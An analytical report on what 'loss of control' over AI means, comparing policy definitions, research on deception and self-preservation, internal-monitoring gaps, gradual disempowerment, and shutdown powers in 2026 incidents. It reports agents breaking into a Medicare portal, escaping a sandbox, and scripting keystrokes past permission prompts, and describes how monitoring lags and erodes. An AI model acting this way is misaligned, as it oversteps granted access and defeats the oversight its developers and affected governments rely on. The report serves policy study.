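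The line is harder to apply when a person sets a model loose. The 2025 edition distinguishes cases in which someone designed or instructed an AI system to undermine human control from cases in which nobody did. Suppose the gang tells its stolen model to spread across the internet and resist every attempt to stop it. As long as the gang can call the model back, someone is in control. Once the model stops responding to the gang's commands, nobody is in control, even though it is still doing roughly what the gang asked for. An outside investigator looking at the damage might be unable to tell whether the gang still had control.

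The 2026 edition kept "anyone" but changed the second half of the definition. As Gruetzemacher quotes it, regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible". If a rogue model were running in forty data centres at known addresses, and the only way to stop it were to cut the power to half a continent, there would be a clear but extremely costly path to regaining control. The 2026 definition would cover this case, while the 2025 definition arguably would not. Conversely, if there were a cheap fix that nobody had found yet, there would be no clear path, but regaining control would be neither costly nor impossible.

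Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 wording to limit the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, which call for a different kind of emergency planning. But the wording is based on how hard it is to regain control, not on how much harm is done in the meantime, so it can also cover less serious cases. For example, a model that nobody could ever delete might sit on obscure servers and do very little. The interim report of 2024 acknowledged that even an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote that such scenarios would vary in severity, but expects most of them to turn out badly.

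One of Gruetzemacher's examples of accidental loss of control also stretches the word "anyone". In it, a society has depended on AI for so long that it cannot collectively decide to switch the systems off. Every system in that society might still have an owner who could switch it off. A power company could turn off its AI but wouldn't, because the lights would go out, and a bank wouldn't because its competitors would keep theirs running. Nobody controls the systems as a whole, although each one is under someone's control. Read strictly, the definition covers this case only if "one or more" systems can mean all the systems in the economy taken together.

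Other attempts to define the term more precisely have mostly focused on severity. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who finds loss of control "poorly defined to date", then describes a scale by the research group Apollo Research. The scale runs from deviations, which cause limited harm, through a "bounded" loss, which is difficult to contain, to a "strict" loss, which is permanent. An official can use it to judge how worried to be, but not to decide whose loss to count, because a developer, a government and a whole population could each suffer a loss at any point on it.

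### Singapore and Beijing

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) gives the widest account of loss of control among these texts. It defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate "outside of human control", with no clear path to regaining it. This is close to the International AI Safety Report's 2025 wording, with "human" in place of "anyone's". More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, took part in the work behind the Consensus.

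Their examples suggest several different holders of control. In a note for policymakers, they discuss developers that now use AI to supervise other AI. They want those developers' systems to remain accessible and controllable, so the control at stake is the developer's. In the same note, they ask for ways to let outside authorities know when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold, which concerns the reach of regulators. The section on assessing the risk ends by discussing AI systems that gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It says people need to keep meaningful control over their institutions, which amounts to societal control.

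Casper and Mindermann also include cases in which people deliberately release highly autonomous agents. They point to projects such as Conway and Moltbook, where agents have pursued goals largely on their own and even earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. Some scientists fear that such agents could become something like an invasive species online.

Someone who deliberately releases an agent gives up control willingly and may be delighted with the result. If the release still counts as a loss of control, the loss must fall on other people, who never agreed to share the internet with the agent. The example therefore makes sense only if "human control" covers more than the control of whoever had the agent before, and people in general have some claim to it. That claim is not explicit in any of the definitions discussed so far.

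This breadth suits a research agenda, because a scientist choosing a project does not need to know whether a given case is legally a loss of control, and policy research is outside the document's scope. Such a broad definition would be harder to turn into a rule. A developer could be in full control of a model that is steadily displacing people from public institutions, and that case would have to count as both a success and a failure of control under the same paragraph of the rule.

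China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, uses "loss of control" in two senses. In the first, which also appears in the other texts, a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In the second, extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and existing systems for controlling such weapons would stop working.

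In the second sense, the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants, but states and the arms-control arrangements they run have lost control of dangerous knowledge. The EU Code treats this danger as a separate risk from loss of control, and California's SB 53 puts it in a separate clause. Two delegations could therefore agree on a sentence about preventing loss of control while one meant only runaway software and the other also meant terrorists getting instructions for making weapons.

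### Any human, or all of them

The word "human" in these texts could mean two things. It may mean people in general, so that an AI system is under human control only if they have some say over it. Or it may only exclude machines, so that control by any person is enough, even an unaccountable one.

The EU Code gives the first reading some support. Its stated objectives include protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. Companies that sign it agree to interpret any unclear parts of its list of risks in light of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to society as a whole. It also lists misalignment with human values, as well as with human intent, as a possible cause of loss of control, and human values include those of people who don't give the model instructions. A company whose model was stolen would be unlikely to satisfy the AI Office by showing that the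 thieves had it under control.

But these passages mostly concern who might be harmed and what might cause the harm. The definition is about the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which the public has never had for any hosted frontier model. If "humans" meant everyone, every such model would have been out of control since it went online, and the definition would not distinguish a model that evades shutdown from one that obeys its engineers.

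A defender of the inclusive reading can answer that people control most things indirectly. Airline passengers, for example, elect governments that license pilots and ground unsafe aircraft. On this view, humans control a model if accountable institutions can have it changed or stopped. This idea of control is attractive, but a text supports it only if it mentions institutions and describes what they must be able to do. Casper and Mindermann come closest to this in a passage about research needs, while the Code's definition does not mention institutions.

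A surveillance system shows how little the second reading requires. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sets the EU and international definitions side by side, then applies a safety-engineering method that requires the analyst to model who or what is in control. Its worked example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. If the agents work perfectly and the agency can stop them at any moment, the system is under control by both definitions, whatever the people whose messages it reads may think. Barrett and colleagues mention authoritarian control as one of the large-scale harms an analyst may want to prevent, and they stress that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still lead to harm. Their method can therefore handle this case, but only if the analyst decides at the start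 to count the citizens' loss.

Diplomatic language has the same gap. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement between two nuclear powers is valuable, but it doesn't specify how many humans should be involved or to whom they should answer. In the United States, the president alone can order their use.

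The vagueness is useful because governments that disagree about elections, courts and the press can still agree that humans should control every machine. They would probably not have agreed on anything more demanding. A narrow definition also separates the problem of an AI system that nobody can stop, which calls for engineers and emergency planners, from that of a government that spies on its citizens, which calls for judges, journalists and voters. Human rights law dealt with government spying long before language models existed.

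Treating the two problems separately works only if both are addressed, and the Code addresses them unevenly. Every signatory must take four risks through the full process, and loss of control is one of them. Concentration of power is only an example for signatories to draw on, and the company that would gain the power decides how seriously to take it.

The second reading better fits the current wording of both the EU Code and the International AI Safety Report. These texts protect everyone from an AI system that nobody controls, and they leave the question of who should control it to other rules. Someone who wants the AI Office to act against a company with too much power over a perfectly obedient model would do better to cite the Code's line on concentration of power than its definition of loss of control.

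## Why do some researchers take the developer's point of view, and what does it leave out?

Researchers who want to measure loss of control have to decide whose control to measure. Two papers from 2026 explicitly choose the developer's. This is practical because researchers can test a developer's control over its model, and the developer can act on the result. But the choice also rules out several ways of losing control before anyone has looked at the evidence.

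### Nineteen studies, eight properties

Uuk and colleagues wanted to know how good the evidence for loss of control is. The EU Code requires companies to assess this risk, but nobody had systematically checked whether the experiments behind the concern were sound. The researchers define loss of control as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

From earlier writing on the subject they took eight properties that could make a model hard to control:

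- agency, the ability to make and carry out plans unaided;
- autonomous replication, or making and maintaining copies of itself;
- goal misgeneralization, which means learning a goal that fits the training but not the real task;
- persuasion;
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the score that training uses;
- self-preservation;
- situational awareness, such as knowing that it is under test;
- strategic deception.

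They then picked 19 studies of these properties, and three of the researchers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure, content validity is whether it covers all of that property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed any of the three counted as "speculative", regardless of its result.

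Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". The two studies of replication had contradictory results, so that property stayed speculative, and situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with only one negative assessment out of seven. In most of those experiments, though, the researchers had prompted or strongly nudged the model towards deceiving. No study received the top rating for external validity.

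"Weakly plausible" is a rating of the evidence and doesn't mean the danger is small. Uuk and colleagues add that better evidence on the worst properties may never exist, because a realistic test could be irresponsible. For example, nobody should release a model on the open internet to find out whether it can spread.

The evidence is also old. The search for studies ended in August 2025 and covered models released by the middle of that year, so it could not include the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in 2026. The conclusion about situational awareness looks the most fragile, since it is the only one that reverses when the raters score more generously.

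### What the definition had already removed

The overall finding is narrower than its wording suggests. Uuk and colleagues start from four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes. For example, an owner might tell an AI assistant to "clear my Friday". Under explicit control, it follows the order literally and deletes everything, including a court date. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and keeps the court date. Under intention-based control, it infers that its owner wants a free afternoon and moves two meetings. Under delegated control, it clears the day without being asked because it predicts that its owner would approve.

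The paper counts only failures of implicit and intention-based control. It excludes explicit control because literal obedience is unsafe, and delegated control because handing over all decisions would itself lead to a loss of control. The second exclusion is odd because, by the paper's own account, people are most certain to lose control when they delegate it.

Another distinction, from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, is between passive and active loss of control. In a *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, or because they trust the results, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In an *active* loss of control, the AI system evades or undermines human oversight, whether or not anyone intended it to.

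Uuk and colleagues assess only active loss of control that nobody intended and that involves a power-seeking system. Such a system gathers resources, preserves itself and resists interference, since these help with almost any goal. They chose this scope because of severity, as a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

That is a fair reason for choosing a topic, but it means that passive loss, deliberate loss and plain unpredictability received no grade, which is different from a low grade. Suppose a city planning office lets an AI system decide building permits. After five years, the staff who used to decide them have left, and no official can explain why one application succeeded and another failed. The developer can still predict the system's decisions and retrain it on request, so control is intact by the paper's definition, although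 the city has lost much of it. The paper lists the missing passive and delegated pathways among its limitations, but an official who reads only the headline could still think it covers loss of control in general.

The developer's point of view also leaves out users. Uuk and colleagues call a system "developer-aligned" if it robustly pursues what its developers intend, and they treat this as enough for control. They also point out that such a system may leave its users with less control, for example when it refuses an instruction that conflicts with its training. Often everyone else would want the refusal, as when a user asks for help with a weapon. But the developer's intentions need not be protective. A shopping assistant trained to favour its developer's own products is still developer-aligned when it hides the cheaper kettle that its user asked for. The user loses some control over the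 purchase, and a measure of the developer's control would not include that loss.

### Drawing the line around the company

The 19 studies cover what models can do, but not whether a company could catch and stop a model that did it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines that question for a company's internal use of its own AI coding agent, which can change the company's software and perhaps the systems that train and test later models. The paper defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm.

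The researchers use public documents to model a generic company with decent safeguards, including restricted environments for the agent, automated monitoring and human review of code. They then apply three methods from safety engineering, a field that developed around industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All three are based on the idea that an accident can happen without any single part failing.

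Several of the weaknesses the researchers found involve delay. Human reviewers may see a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it has ended. By then the company may have merged the agent's code, so an order to stop the agent would be correct but too late to help.

Control can also be lost slowly. Staff grant exceptions to an AI agent's permissions, switch off alarms that never catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken the safeguards. A new model can then be introduced overnight while the alarms are still set for the old one. Even a careful reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may check only that the code matches the explanation, not whether the code should be there.

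Carlucci and colleagues drew these hypotheses from documents and say they have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. But their sources do show that safeguards can fail. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview records incidents in which the model chained exploits to reach the internet, found login credentials, and scripted keystrokes to get past permission prompts.

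Testing the model alone would reveal neither the 30-minute delay nor the slow drift, so it is useful to study the company around it too. Carlucci and colleagues do not look beyond the company. They explain that their main method puts the boundary around whatever the stakeholders have some control over, and here the stakeholders are the developer and its executives. They argue that a wider boundary would mix up losses at different levels and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements that anyone could act on.

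The resulting list of losses has six entries: intellectual property, ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal standing, and "human agency or control" over the company's own infrastructure or code. The humans in the last entry are the company's staff. Because of the boundary, harm to outsiders has no entry of its own and would appear only through its effects on the company, such as a lawsuit or a scandal.

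Carlucci and colleagues concede that this "appears to understate the stakes", because society has losses of its own. If thieves copy a model's weights, the company loses intellectual property and everyone else faces a dangerous model spreading without control. Carlucci and colleagues mention such connections between the company's losses and society's, but treat the two separately.

That separation is right for engineers, who can shorten a 30-minute delay but would not know where to start if told to preserve society's control over its future. But if a company's risk assessment is the only one done, nobody has analysed the risk to society's control.

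### Who can stop the model, according to the companies?

To build their generic company, Carlucci and colleagues combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company documents and the laws that apply. They looked for who does what, and for four tasks they found no named person or team:

- deciding what internal resources a deployed model may reach;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use;
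- reporting safety incidents to the regulator;
- pausing or restricting a model in use, or switching to a weaker but more trusted one.

California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so someone at each company presumably does them.

The last and most striking gap is that the documents name nobody responsible for withdrawing a model from temporary internal use. They do describe a senior safety officer who may approve such use before a full audit.

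Carlucci and colleagues' finding concerns a composite of several companies' documents rather than a particular firm, and they do not claim that the authority is missing in practice. The same safety officer also makes "scaling decisions", which they describe as including restrictions on where a model may run. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 showed that someone there could halt frontier training, but a regulator or a worried employee may have no way to check in advance who has that authority.

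Developers' frameworks are no clearer than the EU Code about whose control they protect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 framework on the potential of AI systems to "undermine human control", where "human" is equally ambiguous. The *Playbook* also notes that OpenAI has discussed loss of control among the societal impacts in one of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

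That wording extends beyond the company, but most of the bodies that would respond are inside it. Carlucci and colleagues list a Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, and a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee at OpenAI. In practice, these frameworks protect society through the developer's control, which works as long as that control serves society's interests.

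### Starting from the damage

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research instead grade a loss of control by how many people it affects, how badly it affects them, and how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their three grades are deviation, bounded loss and strict loss.

The party that loses control changes with the severity of the event, and the developer has no special role at any level. One example of a minor event is a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it not to change anything. The user lost control, but the developer could presumably still have shut the system down. A bounded loss starts at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of threats to the nation. A strict loss ends in human extinction, so humanity loses control.

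This is broader than the company's view, but it measures damage more than control. Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a proxy for severity, and they use the same estimate for persistence because the scenarios they collected seldom gave enough detail to separate the two. A model that permanently escaped everyone's control but did little harm would therefore rank near the bottom, beside the wiped database.

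The method also favours disasters whose cost can be estimated in money. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate. They left out human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method. A monetary measure might even show improvement in that case, since an economy can grow while most people lose their say over it.

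### Every model obeys, and people lose control anyway

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case that this could happen. The argument starts from a claim about why institutions serve people at all, and it doesn't require a rogue model or anyone deliberately using AI to seize power.

People control institutions partly through voting and consumer choice, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit forms of control. Institutions have also always needed people, and this dependence has worked as a safeguard, although nobody designed it as one. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and if it treats them badly enough, they stop paying, fighting or turning up for work. A company needs employees to make its products and customers with wages to buy them. Even culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, so ideas that ruined their followers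 tended not to last.

AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time. As AI systems get better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, companies that keep human staff fall behind those that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people's influence as customers shrinks with them. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies, and runs its offices and much of its army with AI, has less to fear from unhappy citizens. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, including discussion of whether these changes are a problem. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, people with less money have less political influence, and a state they have less influence over will do less to protect their incomes.

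Every developer may still be able to predict, steer and shut down its own model while this happens. The tax office's system collects taxes as the office wishes, and the retailer's system sells what the retailer wants. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning AI with its designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent the outcome. This outcome is closest to what the 2025 International AI Safety Report calls a passive loss of control, the kind that Uuk and colleagues set aside. It would also be hard to describe using Chin and colleagues' control loop, because there is no single controller whose loop has broken.

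Some classifications include losses of control that the developer's point of view leaves out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a category called "gradual loss of control", which it treats as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. In its example, companies adopt capable AI widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. Most of the remedies would then lie "downstream" of the developer, in how society adopts AI and provides for people, and a safety team at an AI company can do very little about either.

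### Would anyone still be in charge?

The main objection, made in a set of rough forum notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans, and that both are familiar dangers.

The notes argue that, in the economy, people who no longer earn wages could still own capital, and governments could tax any money that AI systems somehow earned. In culture, AI may supply most of the content, but people with money would still decide what sells. In the state, a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI were aligned, they would have truthful advisers to warn them that they were about to lose power, and they would need to reach an agreement with only a few others. The notes offer a guess that a world in which *everyone* loses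 power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They add that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "misaligned", because people dispute whose aims an AI system should serve as well as whose control counts. If an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants, gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment, because the developers in that scenario get what they want. If an aligned system has to serve humanity as a whole, the scenario involves misalignment by definition.

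The notes also accept that once states no longer need their citizens' labour, power could drift to capital owners, executives and officials without any of them plotting to seize it. Only a few dozen people out of several billion would then still be in control. That answers the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but not the claim that societal control would be lost.

It is harder to say whether even the few dozen would keep their power. Leaders can keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still works in the king's name, but the king does not set the tax rates. An AI system that is faithful to a ministry or a company might similarly come to treat its nominal head as a formality. But British kings noticed they were losing power, and it took a civil war and a revolution, among other things, to remove it. This suggests that leaders who saw their power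 slipping would resist.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them hardly react as they lose influence. In Jedlička's view, real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and they may do so before the technology arrives. Just as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank, the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself set off a political upheaval that changes how people build and use it.

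This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline, but it is weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Resistance has often worked through the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear, so timing would matter a great deal. A general strike can bring a country to a halt while drivers, clerks and engineers do its work, but it might have no effect ten years after AI systems have taken over those jobs.

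## Can a government control a model that a company runs?

People who want to keep a say over AI will mostly have to act through governments, but governments do not run the leading models. A government controls a hosted model at second hand, by making a company do something. For this regulatory reach to work, four things have to happen in order:

1. Officials find out that there is a problem.
2. A law gives them the power to act on it.
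3. They decide what should happen and order the company to do it.
4. The company is able to carry out the order, and does.

Even a regulator with broad powers must know about a breach before it can act, and its lawful orders have no effect unless the company is able to carry them out.

### Three months without knowing

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

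Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later released to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after going back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email in a routine check the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

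The delay of about 92 days therefore had three parts. For up to 54 days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach. For at least 29 more, OpenAI knew about it but Australia did not. For the last nine, the email had reached one agency but not the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline would shorten only the second part, because a company cannot report a breach it has not found, and the deadline would not affect how quickly a government acts on the report.

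The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that there were no "broader compromises" to the country's network. But Australia's government evidently did not detect the intrusion itself. It depended on a foreign company to notice the intrusion, decide that it was worth reporting, and send the report to the right address. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and its handling of the incident afterwards. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

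### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week before the Medicare breach, the US government learned of a problem and acted within about a day. The difficulties in that case were with the government's legal power and what the company was able to do.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable and heard no objection.

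On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report by researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain.

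Anthropic kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

The letter left US citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

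The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and found minor software flaws, and its later tests showed that several less capable models could find the same ones. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response was disproportionate to the findings.

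### Is answering a question an export?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter requiring a licence for a certain export, and the requirement applies at once. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

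An exported chip leaves the country, whereas Fable's weights stayed on servers while users sent in questions and got answers. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt is such a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code, and the department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

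Commerce could reply that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can take that apart too. Another weakness of the letter is that it relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, while the ban covered citizens of every US ally.

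Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more favorable to the government and considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such access.

These doubts made no difference that night, because Anthropic complied before objecting publicly. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued the government on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and computing power to test them.

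Some of the government's influence did not require an order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models only to a small group of partners. It had told the government who the partners were.

The case shows that a government's control through a company depends heavily on what the company's systems can do. Officials wrote a rule that separated foreigners from Americans, but Anthropic could only apply it by shutting off access for everyone. If the company had held verified passport details, the same letter would have left most American users unaffected. More precise government control would thus require companies to know much more about their users, which would considerably reduce those users' privacy. The officials may not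 have minded that Americans lost access too, since they had asked for a complete shutdown that afternoon. They got one under a law that did not clearly allow them to demand it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

Representatives Lieu and Moran cited the Fable case when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. In his announcement, Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a power designed for shutting down models.

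The bill would require the department to make rules within 90 days of enactment. Under those rules, covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down completely. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the department's cybersecurity agency would work out the details. The agency would have to consider whether an intervention could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

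The bill relies on company reports to inform the government. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include loss of control, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and a model hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring. The department could also subpoena documents and testimony.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify the affected operators and users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, technical data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It would also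 have to explain the order in a report to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense because a model that is attacking a power grid could otherwise continue the attack until the court ruled. However, a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company had an answer from the department, and longer if it had to persuade a court.

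Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company earning $500 million a year from a model, the minimum for coverage, would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more than $20 million a day and could, in principle, treat the fine as a business expense. The Attorney General could then ask a court to intervene.

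Lieu's announcement presents the bill as an answer to both the Fable case and the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, but the text doesn't fit either very well. The bill excludes structured testing, which may include the Hugging Face attack and probably includes what Amazon's researchers were doing with Fable. The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year, and Fable was three days old. Read literally, the test could not cover a new model until the following year, although the department could count a company's earlier models as the same technology or change the definition by rule.

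The bill also has a gap for internal models. Broadband Breakfast notes that it covers systems that companies offer to third parties. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, and OpenAI had not released one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. The bill would give the government a much better legal basis for stopping an established product, but would do less about the new and internal models that caused the 2026 incidents.

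### What the EU can already do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the AI Act to request information from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and have them recalled, according to the timetable set out by the Future of Life Institute. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

The European approach gives regulators more information, because companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports before anything has gone wrong. These companies must also report some incidents much faster than the American bill would require, including within two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. Still, much of this information comes from the developer's own tests and monitoring. The Commission can demand every record a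 company has about an incident, but a company that has not noticed the incident may have no record of it.

### Thirty-five seconds

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which is fast enough to interrupt many attacks. But that speed would have made no difference in the Medicare case, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. Stopping an agent also does not undo its work, such as the small test file the Medicare agent had left on the government's server.

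A government order would take longer than 35 seconds. It has to reach someone at the company who understands it and has the authority to act, and Carlucci and colleagues found that company documents did not always name that person. Anthropic took more than four hours to cut off Fable's users after the letter arrived.

Other companies may also have to act. Anthropic also sells access to its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and many customers build the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig advised these customers to check whether any of their providers could still be sending requests to a suspended model. An order to the developer would not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

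A government also has reason to hesitate before giving an order because of the model's customers. Hospitals and banks may rely on the model, and they may have had no part in whatever went wrong.

### Whose government?

Governments can most easily control companies, people and machines on their own territory. OpenAI is an American company, so Australia could complain to it, investigate it and restrict its business in Australia, but it had no simple way to order changes to an internal agent. A law like the AI Kill Switch Act would not have helped much, because incident reports would go to Washington and nobody would be required to warn the country whose website a model had broken into.

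The US government can switch off a hosted American model for users in other countries, whatever their own governments want. People all over the world lost access to Fable because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. Even if a European regulator had examined the model, approved it and wanted it to stay online, it would still have gone offline.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The US order, by contrast, covered remote access and even employees at their desks.

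The Chinese approach makes sense if the aim is to keep a model under Beijing's control. Beijing can have a model shut down while foreigners use it on a server in China, but once a company installs it in a data centre abroad, the host country's government may be better placed to do so. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, which would be hard to recall anyway. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, so officials will learn of planned exports even before the controls are settled.

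### Does government control mean public control?

The best argument for government control of company-run models is that the public has no other practical way to overrule an AI company. Users can leave a service but cannot inspect it or have it stopped for everyone. An elected government can do both, and voters can remove it if it uses these powers badly. Lieu's announcement cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Even Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written on the day of the order, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it follows a transparent and fair process set out in law.

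The objection is that a government can use the same power for its own ends, or use it well but without having to explain itself. Just Security noted that the government did not at first publish the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. S&P Global (2026) reported from a congressional hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told the hearing that no such review was required. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies.

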